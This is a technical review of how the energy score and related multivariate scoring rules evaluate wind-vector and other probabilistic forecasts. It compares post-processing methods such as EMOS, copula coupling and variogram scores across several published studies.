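Several early studies of the energy score used the University of Washington Mesoscale Ensemble, which forecasts the weather in the Pacific Northwest. Its eight members are runs of one regional weather model on a 12-kilometre grid, each started from a different weather centre's estimate of the state of the atmosphere. The studies compared its 48-hour forecasts of surface wind with measurements at weather stations.

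Gneiting, Stanberry and colleagues used this ensemble in 2008 to illustrate how the energy score can be used to compare point forecasts, ensembles and parametric forecasts of wind vectors on one scale. They also proposed a simple bivariate normal forecast and a method called error dressing, which later researchers developed further or used as a reference. Two later studies, of forecasts for 2003 and 2008, report both the energy score and the Euclidean error for every method.

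### Forecasts for 2003

In *Probabilistic Wind Vector Forecasting Using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging*, Sloughter, Gneiting and Raftery (2013) used observations from about 111 stations a day. They first corrected each ensemble member's bias with a regression on the previous 30 days. Adding a constant vector to the forecasts barely reduced the members' root mean squared vector error, which stayed between 4.3 and 4.5 metres per second. A full linear correction, which can also shrink and turn the forecast wind, lowered it to between 3.7 and 3.9. On one day in February 2003, this correction shrank the forecasts to 40–45 per cent of their length and turned them by 6 to 13 degrees.

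Bayesian model averaging then places a probability distribution around each corrected member and averages the eight distributions, weighting each by how well its member did in the training period. The member that started from the US global model had the largest average weight, 0.32, and the one from the UK Met Office had 0.23. The errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but became nearly normal when Sloughter and colleagues raised each error vector's length to the power 4/5 and kept its direction.

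The table gives the results in metres per second, converted from knots. Climatology here is the distribution of all observed winds, pooled across stations and days. The independent version of Bayesian model averaging models the two wind components separately.

| Forecast | Energy score | Euclidean error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 2.73 | 3.70 | 0.74 |
| Raw ensemble | 2.79 | 3.49 | 0.80 |
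| Independent Bayesian model averaging | 2.28 | 3.19 | 0.71 |
| Bivariate Bayesian model averaging | 2.22 | 3.11 | 0.72 |

The raw ensemble has a better Euclidean error than climatology but a worse energy score. Its members are centred closer to the observed wind but are too close together. A calibrated ensemble's range of wind speeds would have contained 77.8 per cent of the observed speeds, but the raw ensemble's range contained only 42.7 per cent.

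Ensemble size probably also affects the comparison with climatology. The eight members' wind speeds spanned 2.8 metres per second on average. If the speeds are roughly normal, two members' speeds differ by about 1.1 metres per second on average, and their wind vectors differ by at least as much. If Sloughter and colleagues used the usual ensemble formula, the fair score would be lower by at least 1.1/16 = 0.07, just enough to put the raw ensemble ahead of climatology.

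Bivariate Bayesian model averaging lowered the raw ensemble's energy score by 20 per cent and its Euclidean error by 11 per cent. The independent version, which models the two wind components separately, had an energy score 2.5 per cent higher than the bivariate version's and a Euclidean error 2.8 per cent higher. Sloughter and colleagues present this gap as evidence for modelling the components jointly, but the bivariate version's better-placed centres could account for the whole difference in energy score. Its bias correction uses both forecast components to predict each observed one, which separate models normally cannot do.

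### Post-processing methods for 2008

Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2012), in *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors*, compared the raw ensemble with four kinds of post-processing, using 19,282 forecast cases from 79 stations on 291 days in 2008. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is the regression method mentioned at the start.

- Independent EMOS fits a normal distribution to each wind component and treats the two components as independent.
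- Bivariate EMOS fits one bivariate normal distribution, including a correlation between the components.
- Ensemble copula coupling draws eight values for each component from the independent EMOS forecast, then pairs them up in the same pattern as the raw members.
- Error dressing adds 35 recent errors of the ensemble mean to the current ensemble mean, which produces an ensemble of 35 members.

Each method has a regional version, trained on the last 30 days at all stations, and a local version, trained on the last 40 available days at one station.

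Bivariate EMOS has five parameters for each forecast. The mean of each component is a linear function of the ensemble mean, a + bū for the eastward component. The variance is a linear function of the ensemble variance, c + ds². The correlation depends on the direction θ of the ensemble mean wind,

ρ = r cos(kθ + φ) + s,

where k is 1, 2 or 3. Schuhen and colleagues chose this form after finding that the observed correlation in 23,250 cases from 2007 varied strongly with the forecast direction. They fitted the correlation once, from the 2007 data, and updated the other coefficients every day.

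For Seattle–Tacoma Airport on 20 October 2008, the local forecast had mean (0.84, 0.05), variances 1.99 and 4.00 and correlation 0.33. The regional forecast had mean (0.11, −0.19), variances 3.87 and 4.31 and correlation −0.02. The observed wind was (1.45, −0.53). The local forecast was more precise and closer to the outcome. Its Euclidean error was 0.84 and its energy score about 0.77, against 1.38 and 1.03 for the regional forecast.

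Ensemble copula coupling gives the new members the corrected distribution for each component and keeps the raw ensemble's ordering across components. Suppose a raw ensemble has three members, (2, 5), (4, 1) and (9, 3), and the post-processed draws are 1, 3 and 6 for the eastward component and 0, 2 and 4 for the northward one. The first raw member has the lowest eastward and the highest northward value, so the first new member is (1, 4). The same rule gives (3, 0) and (6, 2) for the other two.

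### Results for 2008

The table gives the average scores in metres per second for all stations. If all cases were independent, a calibrated forecast would have a reliability index of about 0.016 by chance alone.

| Method | Energy score | Euclidean error | Ratio | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.47 | 3.01 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Regional independent EMOS | 2.43 | 2.79 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
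| Regional ensemble copula coupling | 2.33 | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Regional error dressing | 2.19 | 3.01 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Regional bivariate EMOS | 2.01 | 2.80 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Local independent EMOS | 2.28 | 2.60 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Local ensemble copula coupling | 2.16 | 2.78 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Local error dressing | 2.07 | 2.87 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Local bivariate EMOS | 1.87 | 2.61 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

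Local bivariate EMOS had the best energy score, 24 per cent below the raw ensemble's, and its Euclidean error was 13 per cent below the ensemble's. Training bivariate EMOS on local rather than regional data lowered both scores by about 7 per cent.

Part of the gain over the raw ensemble arises because Schuhen and colleagues scored the eight raw members with the usual formula, which penalises small ensembles, but scored the EMOS forecasts with 10,000 draws. The penalty would be about 0.25 for eight members with the correct spread, but it was smaller for the raw members because they were too close together. The raw ensemble's fair score would therefore have been above 2.22, and local bivariate EMOS would still have been at least 16 per cent better.

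The energy score can improve while the Euclidean error does not. Regional error dressing had the same Euclidean error as the raw ensemble, 3.01, but its energy score was 11 per cent lower because it had a realistic spread and more members. At Seattle–Tacoma Airport, where the raw ensemble had no visible bias, local bivariate EMOS lowered the Euclidean error only from 2.77 to 2.74, but lowered the energy score from 2.25 to 1.94.

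A wind vector forecast also implies a forecast of the wind speed. Schuhen and colleagues drew 100 vectors from each bivariate EMOS forecast and took their lengths. The local version had an average CRPS of 1.07 for speed, compared with 1.34 for the raw ensemble and 1.08 for a local EMOS method designed specifically for speed. About 14 per cent of the observations were zero because stations recorded speeds below two knots as zero. For this comparison, the researchers replaced each zero with a random speed between zero and two knots.

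### Why eight members had a worse Euclidean error

Regional independent EMOS has a Euclidean error of 2.79. Ensemble copula coupling starts from the same forecast but has an error of 3.00. Schuhen and colleagues attribute the larger error to turning a continuous distribution into a small ensemble.

The size of the increase supports their explanation. The geometric median of eight random draws misses the centre of the normal forecast by chance. In large samples from a bivariate normal distribution with independent components and equal variances, the geometric median of n draws has a variance of 1/(0.785n) times the variance of a single draw. For n = 8 this ratio is 0.16, which raises the expected Euclidean error by a factor of √1.16, or about 1.08. Multiplying 2.79 by this factor gives 3.00, which matches the reported value. For the local version, the same calculation gives 2.80, and the reported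 value is 2.78.

Drawing only eight members should also have worsened the energy score by about 0.25, but the score improved from 2.43 to 2.33. Schuhen and colleagues attribute the improvement to ensemble copula coupling, which restores the dependence between the components that independent EMOS ignores. Restoring dependence does improve the score, but it would have had to lower it by about 0.35, or 13 per cent, to produce this result with so few members. That is more than dependence between two wind components can plausibly contribute.

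### The unexplained 21 per cent gap

Regional independent EMOS has an energy score of 2.43, 21 per cent above the 2.01 of bivariate EMOS, and the local versions differ by 22 per cent. According to Schuhen and colleagues, the two methods have essentially identical means and variances, so ignoring the correlation between the wind components appears to raise the score by more than a fifth.

Pinson and Tastu showed in 2013 that this cannot be right for normal distributions. If a two-dimensional normal forecast has the correct means and variances but ignores the correlation, its expected energy score is at most 7.4 per cent above that of the true distribution, and reaches that limit only when the components are perfectly correlated. A score 7.4 per cent above 2.01 would be 2.16. Pinson and Tastu write that the 2012 wind results are well above their limit "for reasons we cannot explain". They cite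 the online version of the article by Schuhen and colleagues, which appeared in *Monthly Weather Review* later in 2012, so the gap was probably still there after the January 2012 manuscript used for the table above.

The correlations in the wind data were also far from ±1. The fitted regional model has r = 0.20 and s = −0.15, so its correlation always lies between −0.35 and 0.05. If the true correlation were −0.35 in every case, ignoring it would raise the expected energy score by only 0.4 per cent, or about 0.01 metres per second. At Seattle–Tacoma Airport, where the fitted coefficients imply correlations of at most about 0.3, the local independent forecast scored 2.40, which is 24 per cent higher than the bivariate forecast's 1.94.

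For a correct normal forecast, the energy score is the Euclidean error divided by √2, or about 0.707 times the error. Bivariate EMOS has a Euclidean error of 2.80, so its energy score should be about 1.98, close to the reported 2.01. Independent EMOS has nearly the same Euclidean error, so it should also score about 2.0, but its reported energy score is 0.87 times its Euclidean error rather than 0.707.

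The documented calculations do not explain this ratio. According to its appendix, the 2012 study scored both forecasts the same way, using 10,000 draws and the distances between successive draws. With that many draws, the random error in a single score is about 0.01 metres per second, and averaging over 19,282 cases nearly eliminates it. The forecasts' centres do not explain the ratio either, since their Euclidean errors are almost equal, at 2.79 and 2.80.

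A wrong spread could produce such a ratio. For a normal forecast with the right centre, the standard deviation would have to be either about 2.25 times the correct one or about a fifth of it. The rank histogram of independent EMOS has a hump, which is consistent with a forecast that is too wide. But ensemble copula coupling uses the same distributions for the two components as independent EMOS, and its histogram is almost flat, with a reliability index of 0.02. If those distributions had been more than twice as wide as they should be, the coupled ensemble would have been too wide as well.

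The score of ensemble copula coupling also fits the bivariate result better. An ensemble of eight random draws should score about 2.26 if the forecast it is drawn from scores 2.01, and about 2.68 if that forecast scores 2.43. The coupled ensemble scored 2.33. For the local versions, the expected scores are 2.10 and 2.51, and the reported score is 2.16.

These calculations suggest that the scores of independent EMOS are too high, but neither study documents a cause. The 21 per cent should therefore not be taken as a measure of how much modelling the correlation improves the forecasts. The 24 per cent gain over the raw ensemble does not depend on the scores of independent EMOS.

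Dependence copied from a small ensemble is subject to large sampling error. A correlation estimated from eight members has a standard error of about 0.38 when the true correlation is zero, which is larger than any correlation in the fitted regional model. Schuhen and colleagues therefore recommend a fitted correlation for small ensembles and consider ensemble copula coupling better suited to large ones, such as ECMWF's 50-member ensemble.

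### Correcting the wind direction

Lang, Mayr and colleagues (2019), in *Bivariate Gaussian models for wind vectors in a distributional regression framework*, tested a more flexible regression at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The stations were on plains, in the foreland of the Alps and in an alpine valley. The forecasts came from the ECMWF ensemble between 2010 and 2016, for 12 to 72 hours ahead.

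The baseline model in this study resembles independent EMOS. It predicts the eastward wind from the eastward forecast and the northward wind from the northward forecast, with coefficients that change smoothly through the year. Treating the two components separately causes errors in mountains, because the weather model's grid spacing was about 30 kilometres and a valley in the model can run in a different direction from the real one.

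Suppose the model's valley runs north–south and the real one runs from south-west to north-east. When the model forecasts 5 metres per second towards the north, the real wind is about (3.5, 3.5), and when it forecasts the same speed towards the south, the real wind is about (−3.5, −3.5). The forecast eastward component is zero in both cases, so the baseline predicts the same eastward wind. A model that predicts each component from both forecast components can correct the direction.

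Lang and colleagues let this rotation depend on the season and the forecast wind direction. The rotation model clearly improved the forecasts at all the stations compared with the baseline. They then added a correlation between the components in four ways:

- a correlation copied from the ensemble members
- a correlation that does not depend on the forecast wind
- a correlation that depends on the forecast wind direction
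- a correlation that depends on both the direction and the speed

Modelling the correlation brought only small improvements, and only at stations in alpine valleys. This is consistent with the theoretical limit and the small gap in the 2003 data, and it makes the 2012 result look more exceptional.

The 2012 and 2019 correlation models differ partly in how the researchers fitted them. Schuhen and colleagues divided the forecast winds into nine groups, eight of them by direction, and fitted a curve to the correlations in those eight. At a single station, some directions may have very few observations. Lang and colleagues estimated the means, variances and correlation together, using smooth functions that return to the same value after a full circle.

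### Newer models for German stations

Buchner and colleagues trained their seven models for German stations on ECMWF ensemble forecasts from January 2016 to May 2018 and tested them on forecasts up to the end of 2020.

Two of the models are simplified versions of Lang and colleagues' regressions and serve as benchmarks. One treats the components as independent and the other models their correlation. The remaining five are new:

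- Gradient-boosted EMOS also assumes a bivariate normal distribution, but chooses from 15 predictors, including temperature, pressure and humidity. It changes one coefficient at a time, always the one that most improves the fit, and stops early, so unhelpful predictors keep a coefficient of zero.
- A neural network predicts the parameters of a bivariate normal distribution. It is the only model that does not have a separate fit for each station.
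- Three vine copula models do not require the joint distribution to be normal. The simplest uses only Gaussian two-variable pieces, the next allows other parametric shapes, and the most flexible also allows shapes without a fixed formula.

The new methods improved on the bivariate benchmark. The neural network and the most flexible vine copula model did best overall.

The scores of these models cannot be compared with those for 2008, because the German forecasts are for 24 rather than 48 hours ahead, cover different stations and years, and start from a different ensemble.

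The improvement over the benchmark also does not show how much modelling dependence helps by itself. The boosted model has information about temperature, pressure and humidity that the benchmark lacks, which could help it place the centre of the forecast better. The benchmark's correlation model is crude. Its main predictor is the wind direction in degrees multiplied by the wind speed, so the predicted correlation can jump when the direction passes from 359 degrees to 1 degree, although the wind has hardly changed. Lang and colleagues' circular functions avoid this jump.

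## How well does the energy score detect errors in the dependence between components?

Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score, but the margin may be tiny. A score's discrimination is how strongly it separates good forecasts from worse ones. Many researchers believe the energy score discriminates poorly between forecasts that differ only in the dependence between components. Others reply that these critics measured discrimination incorrectly.

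### Errors in the mean, the variance and the correlation

The debate began with Pinson and Tastu. Their formal definition of discrimination requires the better forecast to have the better score for every outcome, which no score can achieve, since a lucky guess can beat the truth on a single day. In their experiments they used a weaker measure, the relative change in the expected score:

(S(F, G) − S(G, G)) / S(G, G),

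where G is the true distribution and F the forecast.

They simulated 1,000 outcomes from a bivariate normal distribution and compared the true forecast with forecasts that had the wrong mean, variance or correlation. The energy score rose steeply with errors in the mean, less with errors in the variance and hardly at all with errors in the correlation. For the same relative error in the variance, forecasts that were too narrow scored worse than forecasts that were too wide.

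According to Pinson and Tastu, the changes in the energy score caused by errors in the mean and in the variance differ by a factor of 50. But they tested errors in the mean of up to 15 standard deviations, far larger than a forecaster would plausibly make. The table gives the exact expected losses for moderate errors when the true distribution has two independent normal components with standard deviation 1. It includes the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better.

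| Error in the forecast | Relative loss, energy score | Loss, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean off by half a standard deviation in both components | 12.3% | 0.25 |
| Half the correct variance | 2.5% | 0.31 |
| Twice the correct variance | 3.5% | 0.19 |
| Correlation 0.4 instead of 0 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| Correlation 0.8 instead of 0 | 2.8% | 1.27 |

The logarithmic score penalizes a false correlation of 0.8 far more than any of these other errors. The energy score penalizes it about as much as a moderate error in the variance and much less than a shift of half a standard deviation.

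### The calculation in two dimensions

Suppose both components have variance 1 and the forecast has the correct means and variances. The true correlation is ρ and the forecast correlation is ρ̂. The difference X − Y between a forecast draw and the outcome is then normal, with variance 2 + (ρ + ρ̂) along one diagonal and 2 − (ρ + ρ̂) along the other. Averaging its length gives

E‖X − Y‖ = √π · a((ρ + ρ̂)/2),

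where a(r) is the average of √(1 + r cos φ) over all angles φ. The same formula with r = ρ̂ gives the mean distance between two forecast draws, so the expected energy score is

√π · [a((ρ + ρ̂)/2) − ½ a(ρ̂)].

The function a changes little with r. It is 1 at r = 0, 0.990 at 0.4, 0.951 at 0.8 and 0.900 at 1. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecaster assumes independence, the expected score is 1.772 × (0.990 − 0.5) = 0.868. The true forecast has an expected score of 0.843, so ignoring a strong correlation raises the expected score by only 2.9 per cent.

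The energy score is not very sensitive to errors in correlation because the mean squared distance between two independent draws is twice the total variance, whatever the correlation. Correlation only affects how much the distance varies between pairs of draws, which has little effect on the mean distance. For small errors the relative loss is about (ρ − ρ̂)²/32, so an error of 0.2 in the correlation gives a relative loss of little more than 0.1 per cent.

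| True correlation | Forecast correlation | Relative loss, energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 7.4% |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 10.2% |
| 1 | −1 | 22.1% |

A forecaster who gets the sign of the correlation wrong can lose more than 7.4 per cent, as the last two rows show. Pinson and Tastu presented that figure as a bound for all errors in correlation, but their graphs cover only correlations between 0 and 1. They also point out that a forecast that overstates a correlation loses more than one that understates it by the same amount, which gives forecasters a reason to keep assuming independence. In the table, a forecast of 0.8 when the truth is 0.4 loses nearly twice as much as a forecast of 0.

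The bound increases with the number of components. Pinson and Tastu calculated it for up to 300 components and found that it levels off below 15 per cent. The limit is 14.8 per cent, for a forecaster who treats perfectly correlated components as independent. Real components are never perfectly correlated, so differences in practice are smaller.

Pinson and Tastu suggested that a different distance might improve the score. Changing the exponent β does not increase the relative loss, because for small errors in the correlation that loss is proportional to β(2 − β), which is largest when β = 1.

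### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed a score that looks at the differences between components. Geostatisticians use the same idea, the variogram, to describe how quickly a quantity such as the ore content of rock changes with distance. The variogram score of order p is

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)², summed over all pairs i and j,

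where X is a draw from the forecast and the weights wᵢⱼ are non-negative. The usual choices for p are 0.5, 1 and 2. The weights can all be 1, or they can be larger for stations that are close together.

Suppose two ensembles forecast the eastward wind at two neighbouring stations. The first has the members (2, 2), (4, 4) and (9, 9), and the second has (2, 4), (4, 9) and (9, 2). The outcome is (5, 5). Both ensembles contain the values 2, 4 and 9 at each station, so they have the same CRPS there and differ only in the dependence between the stations.

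In the first ensemble, the stations always have the same wind, so every difference is zero. The observed difference is also zero, so the variogram score is zero. In the second ensemble, the differences are 2, 5 and 7. With p = 0.5, the mean of their square roots is 2.099, and its square is 4.40. The sum counts the pair of stations twice, so the score is 8.81.

| Ensemble | Energy score | Variogram score (p = 0.5) |
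|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), (4, 4), (9, 9) | 1.57 | 0 |
| (2, 4), (4, 9), (9, 2) | 1.73 | 8.81 |
| (12, 12), (14, 14), (19, 19) | 11.94 | 0 |

The variogram score reacts strongly because the variance of the difference between two components depends directly on their correlation. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ), which falls from 2 to 0.4 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.8. The mean distance between two draws falls by only 5 per cent over the same range.

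The last row of the table shows a serious weakness of the variogram score. All the forecasts are now 10 metres per second higher, but the differences between stations are the same, so the score is still perfect. For this reason, *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) warns against using the variogram score on its own.

The score is proper because each term is a squared error, and the true forecast gives the true mean of |Yᵢ − Yⱼ|^p for each pair. But any other forecast with the same means for all pairs gets the same score, so the score is not strictly proper. In the example, all ensembles whose members have equal winds at the two stations get the same score.

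The variogram score also depends on the sign convention of the components. If a forecaster counts westward wind at the second station as positive, a correlation of 0.8 becomes −0.8 and the variogram score changes, while the energy score stays the same. The variogram score therefore suits the same quantity at neighbouring stations better than the two components of a single wind vector.

In Scheuerer and Hamill's simulations, the variogram score distinguished between forecasts with different correlations much more clearly than the energy score did. They found the same for post-processed wind speed forecasts at five wind parks in Colorado.

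### Size of a difference and chance of finding it

In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Florian Ziel and Kevin Berk disagree with how Pinson and Tastu measured discrimination. They argue that it should be judged by whether a test can detect the difference, not by the relative change in a score. A simple example supports them. Adding 1 to every energy score would make all relative changes smaller but would not change any comparison between forecasters.

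They repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws from each forecast. In addition to the energy score and the variogram score with p = 1, they used the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is

log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ),

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the forecast. For a normal forecast it is twice the logarithmic score, apart from a constant. For other forecasts it is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends on the forecast only through μ and Σ.

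The relative changes confirmed Pinson and Tastu's results. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by only 5 per cent, the variogram score by about 25 per cent and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175 per cent.

In the Diebold–Mariano test, however, the statistic for the energy score was about 4 or more when the true correlation was 0 and the forecast correlation was at most −0.5 or at least 0.4. The statistic for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is ideal for normal forecasts, reached that level at −0.4 and 0.4. The statistic for the variogram score reached it at −0.5 and 0.6, so the variogram score was less sensitive than the energy score.

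The power of the test depends on the mean difference between the two forecasts' scores divided by the standard deviation of that difference from case to case. If the true components are independent and the forecast has a small correlation ρ̂, this ratio works out to about 0.50 ρ̂ for the logarithmic score, 0.45 ρ̂ for the energy score, 0.33 ρ̂ for the variogram score with p = 1 and 0.29 ρ̂ with p = 0.5. The mean difference in the energy score is tiny, but the two forecasts get almost the same energy score in every case, so the standard deviation is tiny too.

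The table shows roughly how many independent cases a verifier needs for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level when the forecast correlation is 0.2 instead of 0.

| Score | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 780 |
| Energy | 970 |
| Variogram, p = 1 | 1,790 |
| Variogram, p = 0.5 | 2,260 |

An error of 0.2 in a correlation is hard to detect with any score. Detecting it takes about a quarter more cases with the energy score than with the logarithmic score, which is a modest increase for a score that doesn't require a density.

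The variogram score does better when the true correlation is strongly positive. With p = 1, about 12 cases are enough to detect a forecaster who ignores a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation is −0.8, about 280 are needed, because the difference between the components is then large and variable even under the true forecast. Ziel and Berk observed this asymmetry in their simulations, but not for the energy and Dawid–Sebastiani scores.

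These numbers apply only if the verifier can calculate the scores exactly. An energy score estimated from 1,000 draws with successive pairs has a standard error of about 0.013 when the components have standard deviation 1. In the example with ρ̂ = 0.2, the true difference between the two forecasts' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.012 from case to case. If the verifier simulates the two forecasts separately, the simulation noise is larger than this variation between cases, and the number of cases needed roughly triples. The verifier can reduce the noise by using exact formulas, more draws or the same random numbers for both forecasts.

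In a second experiment, Ziel and Berk tested six wrong forecasts of a bivariate normal distribution with correlation 0.707. The forecasts had errors in the mean, variance or correlation, chosen so that all six had the same expected loss under the logarithmic score. With 256 cases, the average test statistics ranged from 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score and from 3 to 8 for the energy score. For the variogram score they ranged from 3 to 9, excluding errors in the mean. The variogram score cannot detect a shift common to both components.

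These results weaken the case against the energy score, but only for two components with normal distributions, known margins and thousands of draws.

### Scoring the dependence separately

Ziel and Berk also proposed a score for the dependence alone. Any joint distribution can be split into the distributions of the separate components, called the margins, and a copula, which describes the dependence. To obtain the copula, one replaces each component's value with the probability that the component is at most that value. Each component is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only the dependence remains.

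Their marginal-copula score multiplies the average CRPS of the components by an energy score for the copula. They chose a product because the CRPS has the unit of the data and the copula score has no unit, so the relative weight of the two in a sum would depend on that unit.

The observed outcome also has to be converted into probabilities, and this requires the true margins, which nobody knows. Using the forecast's margins instead can reward a bad forecast. If the forecast is too wide, the outcomes seem to fall near the middle of its distribution too often, and the wrong forecast can get a better copula score than the true one. Ziel and Berk therefore rank the converted outcomes over the whole test period and spread them evenly. This gives a measure for a whole set of cases rather than a penalty for each one. Their proof of strict propriety assumes that the true margins are known.

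In their two experiments, the new score's relative change overstated its sensitivity. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the relative change was 12 per cent, more than twice that of the energy score. But the new score's test statistics were smaller than the energy score's, averaging only 2 to 5 in the second experiment. The copula part alone detected errors in correlation about as well as the ordinary energy score, but it cannot detect errors in the margins.

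### A comparison with financial data

Carol Alexander and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, wanted a more realistic test than one with two normal variables. They fitted eight forecasting models to daily data up to 2018 on eight exchange rates, eight US interest rates and eight commodity indices. They treated each model in turn as the truth and simulated 5,000 outcomes from it for one date in every quarter. For each outcome they scored all eight models with the energy score and with variogram scores of order 0.5, 1 and 2.

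Their main measure is the error rate, the share of single outcomes for which a wrong model scores better than the true one. The rates below are for a true model with changing volatilities and correlations.

| Score | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Variogram, p = 0.5 | 31–32% |
| Variogram, p = 1, and energy | 39–42% |
| Variogram, p = 2 | 50–54% |

The ranking of the scores was similar when other models were the truth, though the energy score often beat the variogram score with p = 1 for interest rates. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend the variogram score with p = 0.5. They attribute the poor result for p = 2 to squaring, which lets a few outcomes with large differences between components dominate the average. With p = 0.5 the score responds most to small differences.

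Alexander and colleagues also calculated the ratio of the average model's score to the true model's. It was 1.23 for the energy score and 2.79, 5.30 and 78.13 for the variogram scores with p = 0.5, 1 and 2. The variogram score with p = 2 had by far the largest ratio but also the highest error rate, and they conclude that the ratio alone is inadequate. This agrees with Ziel and Berk's objection to relative changes.

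The error rate is also limited because it measures how often a wrong model scores better than the true one, but not by how much. Verifiers compare average scores over many cases, so they can still identify the true model quickly using a score with an error rate of 40 per cent, if the wrong model scores only slightly better when it beats the true one and much worse when it does not.

The study also provides little evidence about dependence on its own, because most of the eight models differ mainly in their margins or in the length of the data used to fit them. The closest test compares two models that differ only in whether the correlations change over time. With 100 outcomes, every score sometimes ranked the model with constant correlations above the true one, and the energy score did so more often than the variogram scores with p = 0.5 and 1.

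### How many cases are needed with more components

The most systematic study of sample sizes is *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, by Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023). They built 19 pairs of a true distribution and a wrong forecast, and adjusted the size of each error so that the logarithmic score would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it from 30 cases. They chose this benchmark because Neyman and Pearson proved that the likelihood is the best basis for telling two known distributions apart. They then measured the probability that other scores would detect the same errors from 30 cases.

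The table gives some of their results, averaged over different numbers of components. For each number of components, they took the best result over different numbers of forecast draws.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| All standard deviations too small | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Equal positive correlations missing | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
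| Correlations with alternating signs missing | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Correlations within separate pairs missing | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| One part of a mixture distribution missing | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The CRPS averaged over the components cannot detect correlations, so 0.08 is the level expected by chance. This is above the nominal 0.05 because the table uses the best of several results.

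The energy and variogram scores were about equally good at detecting correlations that affected all components. When only separate pairs were correlated, the energy score detected almost nothing and the variogram score did slightly better. Both were far less sensitive than the logarithmic score. A score with a detection probability of 0.25 in 30 cases needs roughly 200 cases to reach 0.8, and one with a probability of 0.11 needs about 1,000. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the two scores need hundreds or thousands of cases to match the logarithmic score. The machine-learning studies they reviewed used 5 to 57 cases per data set.

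These results are much worse for the energy score than those of Ziel and Berk. One difference is the number of components. A distance that adds up many components changes little when a few pairs are wrongly correlated. Another difference is the number of draws. With 16 components, a version of the energy score that takes less computation needed at least 8,192 draws to reach a detection probability of 50 per cent.

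The Dawid–Sebastiani score was best at detecting errors in correlations, but those tests used normal distributions, which the score assumes. It failed for the mixture distributions. It also needs the inverse of the forecast's covariance matrix, which doesn't exist if an ensemble has no more members than components, so it can't score a 50-member ensemble for 100 stations.

Marcotte and colleagues tuned the errors to be barely detectable, but some real errors are far larger. In a separate test, they used a model of electricity output from solar power plants, with 9,864 values per forecast, 100 draws and 30 cases. They imagined a manager who uses the forecasts to decide which plants to shut for maintenance and how much electricity to promise buyers. A manager who ignores the dependence may keep open only plants in one region, where one bank of cloud could cause a shortfall.

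| Error | Fall in profit | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All values 5% too high | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All values 0.05 too high | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Here the energy score always detected the missing correlations, although it often missed the constant shift that cost the manager the most money. The score can therefore detect errors in dependence. How well it does so depends on how strong the real dependence is, how many components share it and how many cases the verifier has.

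### Shuffling the ensemble members

With real forecasts the true distribution is unknown, so a verifier cannot calculate how much an error in the dependence worsens the score. But the verifier can remove the dependence from an ensemble and see how the score changes. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, shuffle the members' values separately at each station. Every station keeps the same set of values, so its CRPS does not change, but the dependence between stations disappears. The second ensemble in the example above, (2, 4), (4, 9) and (9, 2), is the first one shuffled in this way. Its energy score is 10 per cent higher than that of the first, and its variogram score is 8.81 instead of 0.

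Howard and Barnes trained a diffusion model, a type of neural network that produces random samples, to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. They tested it on 184 starting dates between 2022 and 2025, with 500 members per forecast. They compared its forecasts with random past values from the same week of the year.

The model had a better CRPS than the past values at all lead times. Its energy score was better at short lead times and about equal at long ones. Its variogram score was worse at every lead time.

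Shuffling showed that the dependence between stations contributed little to the energy score, barely more than in the sample of past values, but much more to the variogram score. The contribution to the energy score was still statistically significant, so the score did react to dependence, although Howard and Barnes conclude that it did not reveal the failure. The good forecasts at the separate stations outweighed the poor dependence between them, as one would expect from a score of the whole distribution.

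The variogram score also responds to errors in the variances and to biases that differ between stations, so it doesn't measure dependence alone either. The strongest sign of a real fault in the dependence comes from single pairs. The gauges at Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98, had the largest deficit, and Howard and Barnes think the model made the dependence between them too strong.

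They then looked for the cause in a simple simulated atmosphere with 40 variables, where they could generate as much data as they needed. More training data did not close the gap between the CRPS and the variogram score. An ensemble that ran the true equations from slightly altered starting points had little or no gap, while the diffusion model and a second neural network both had one.

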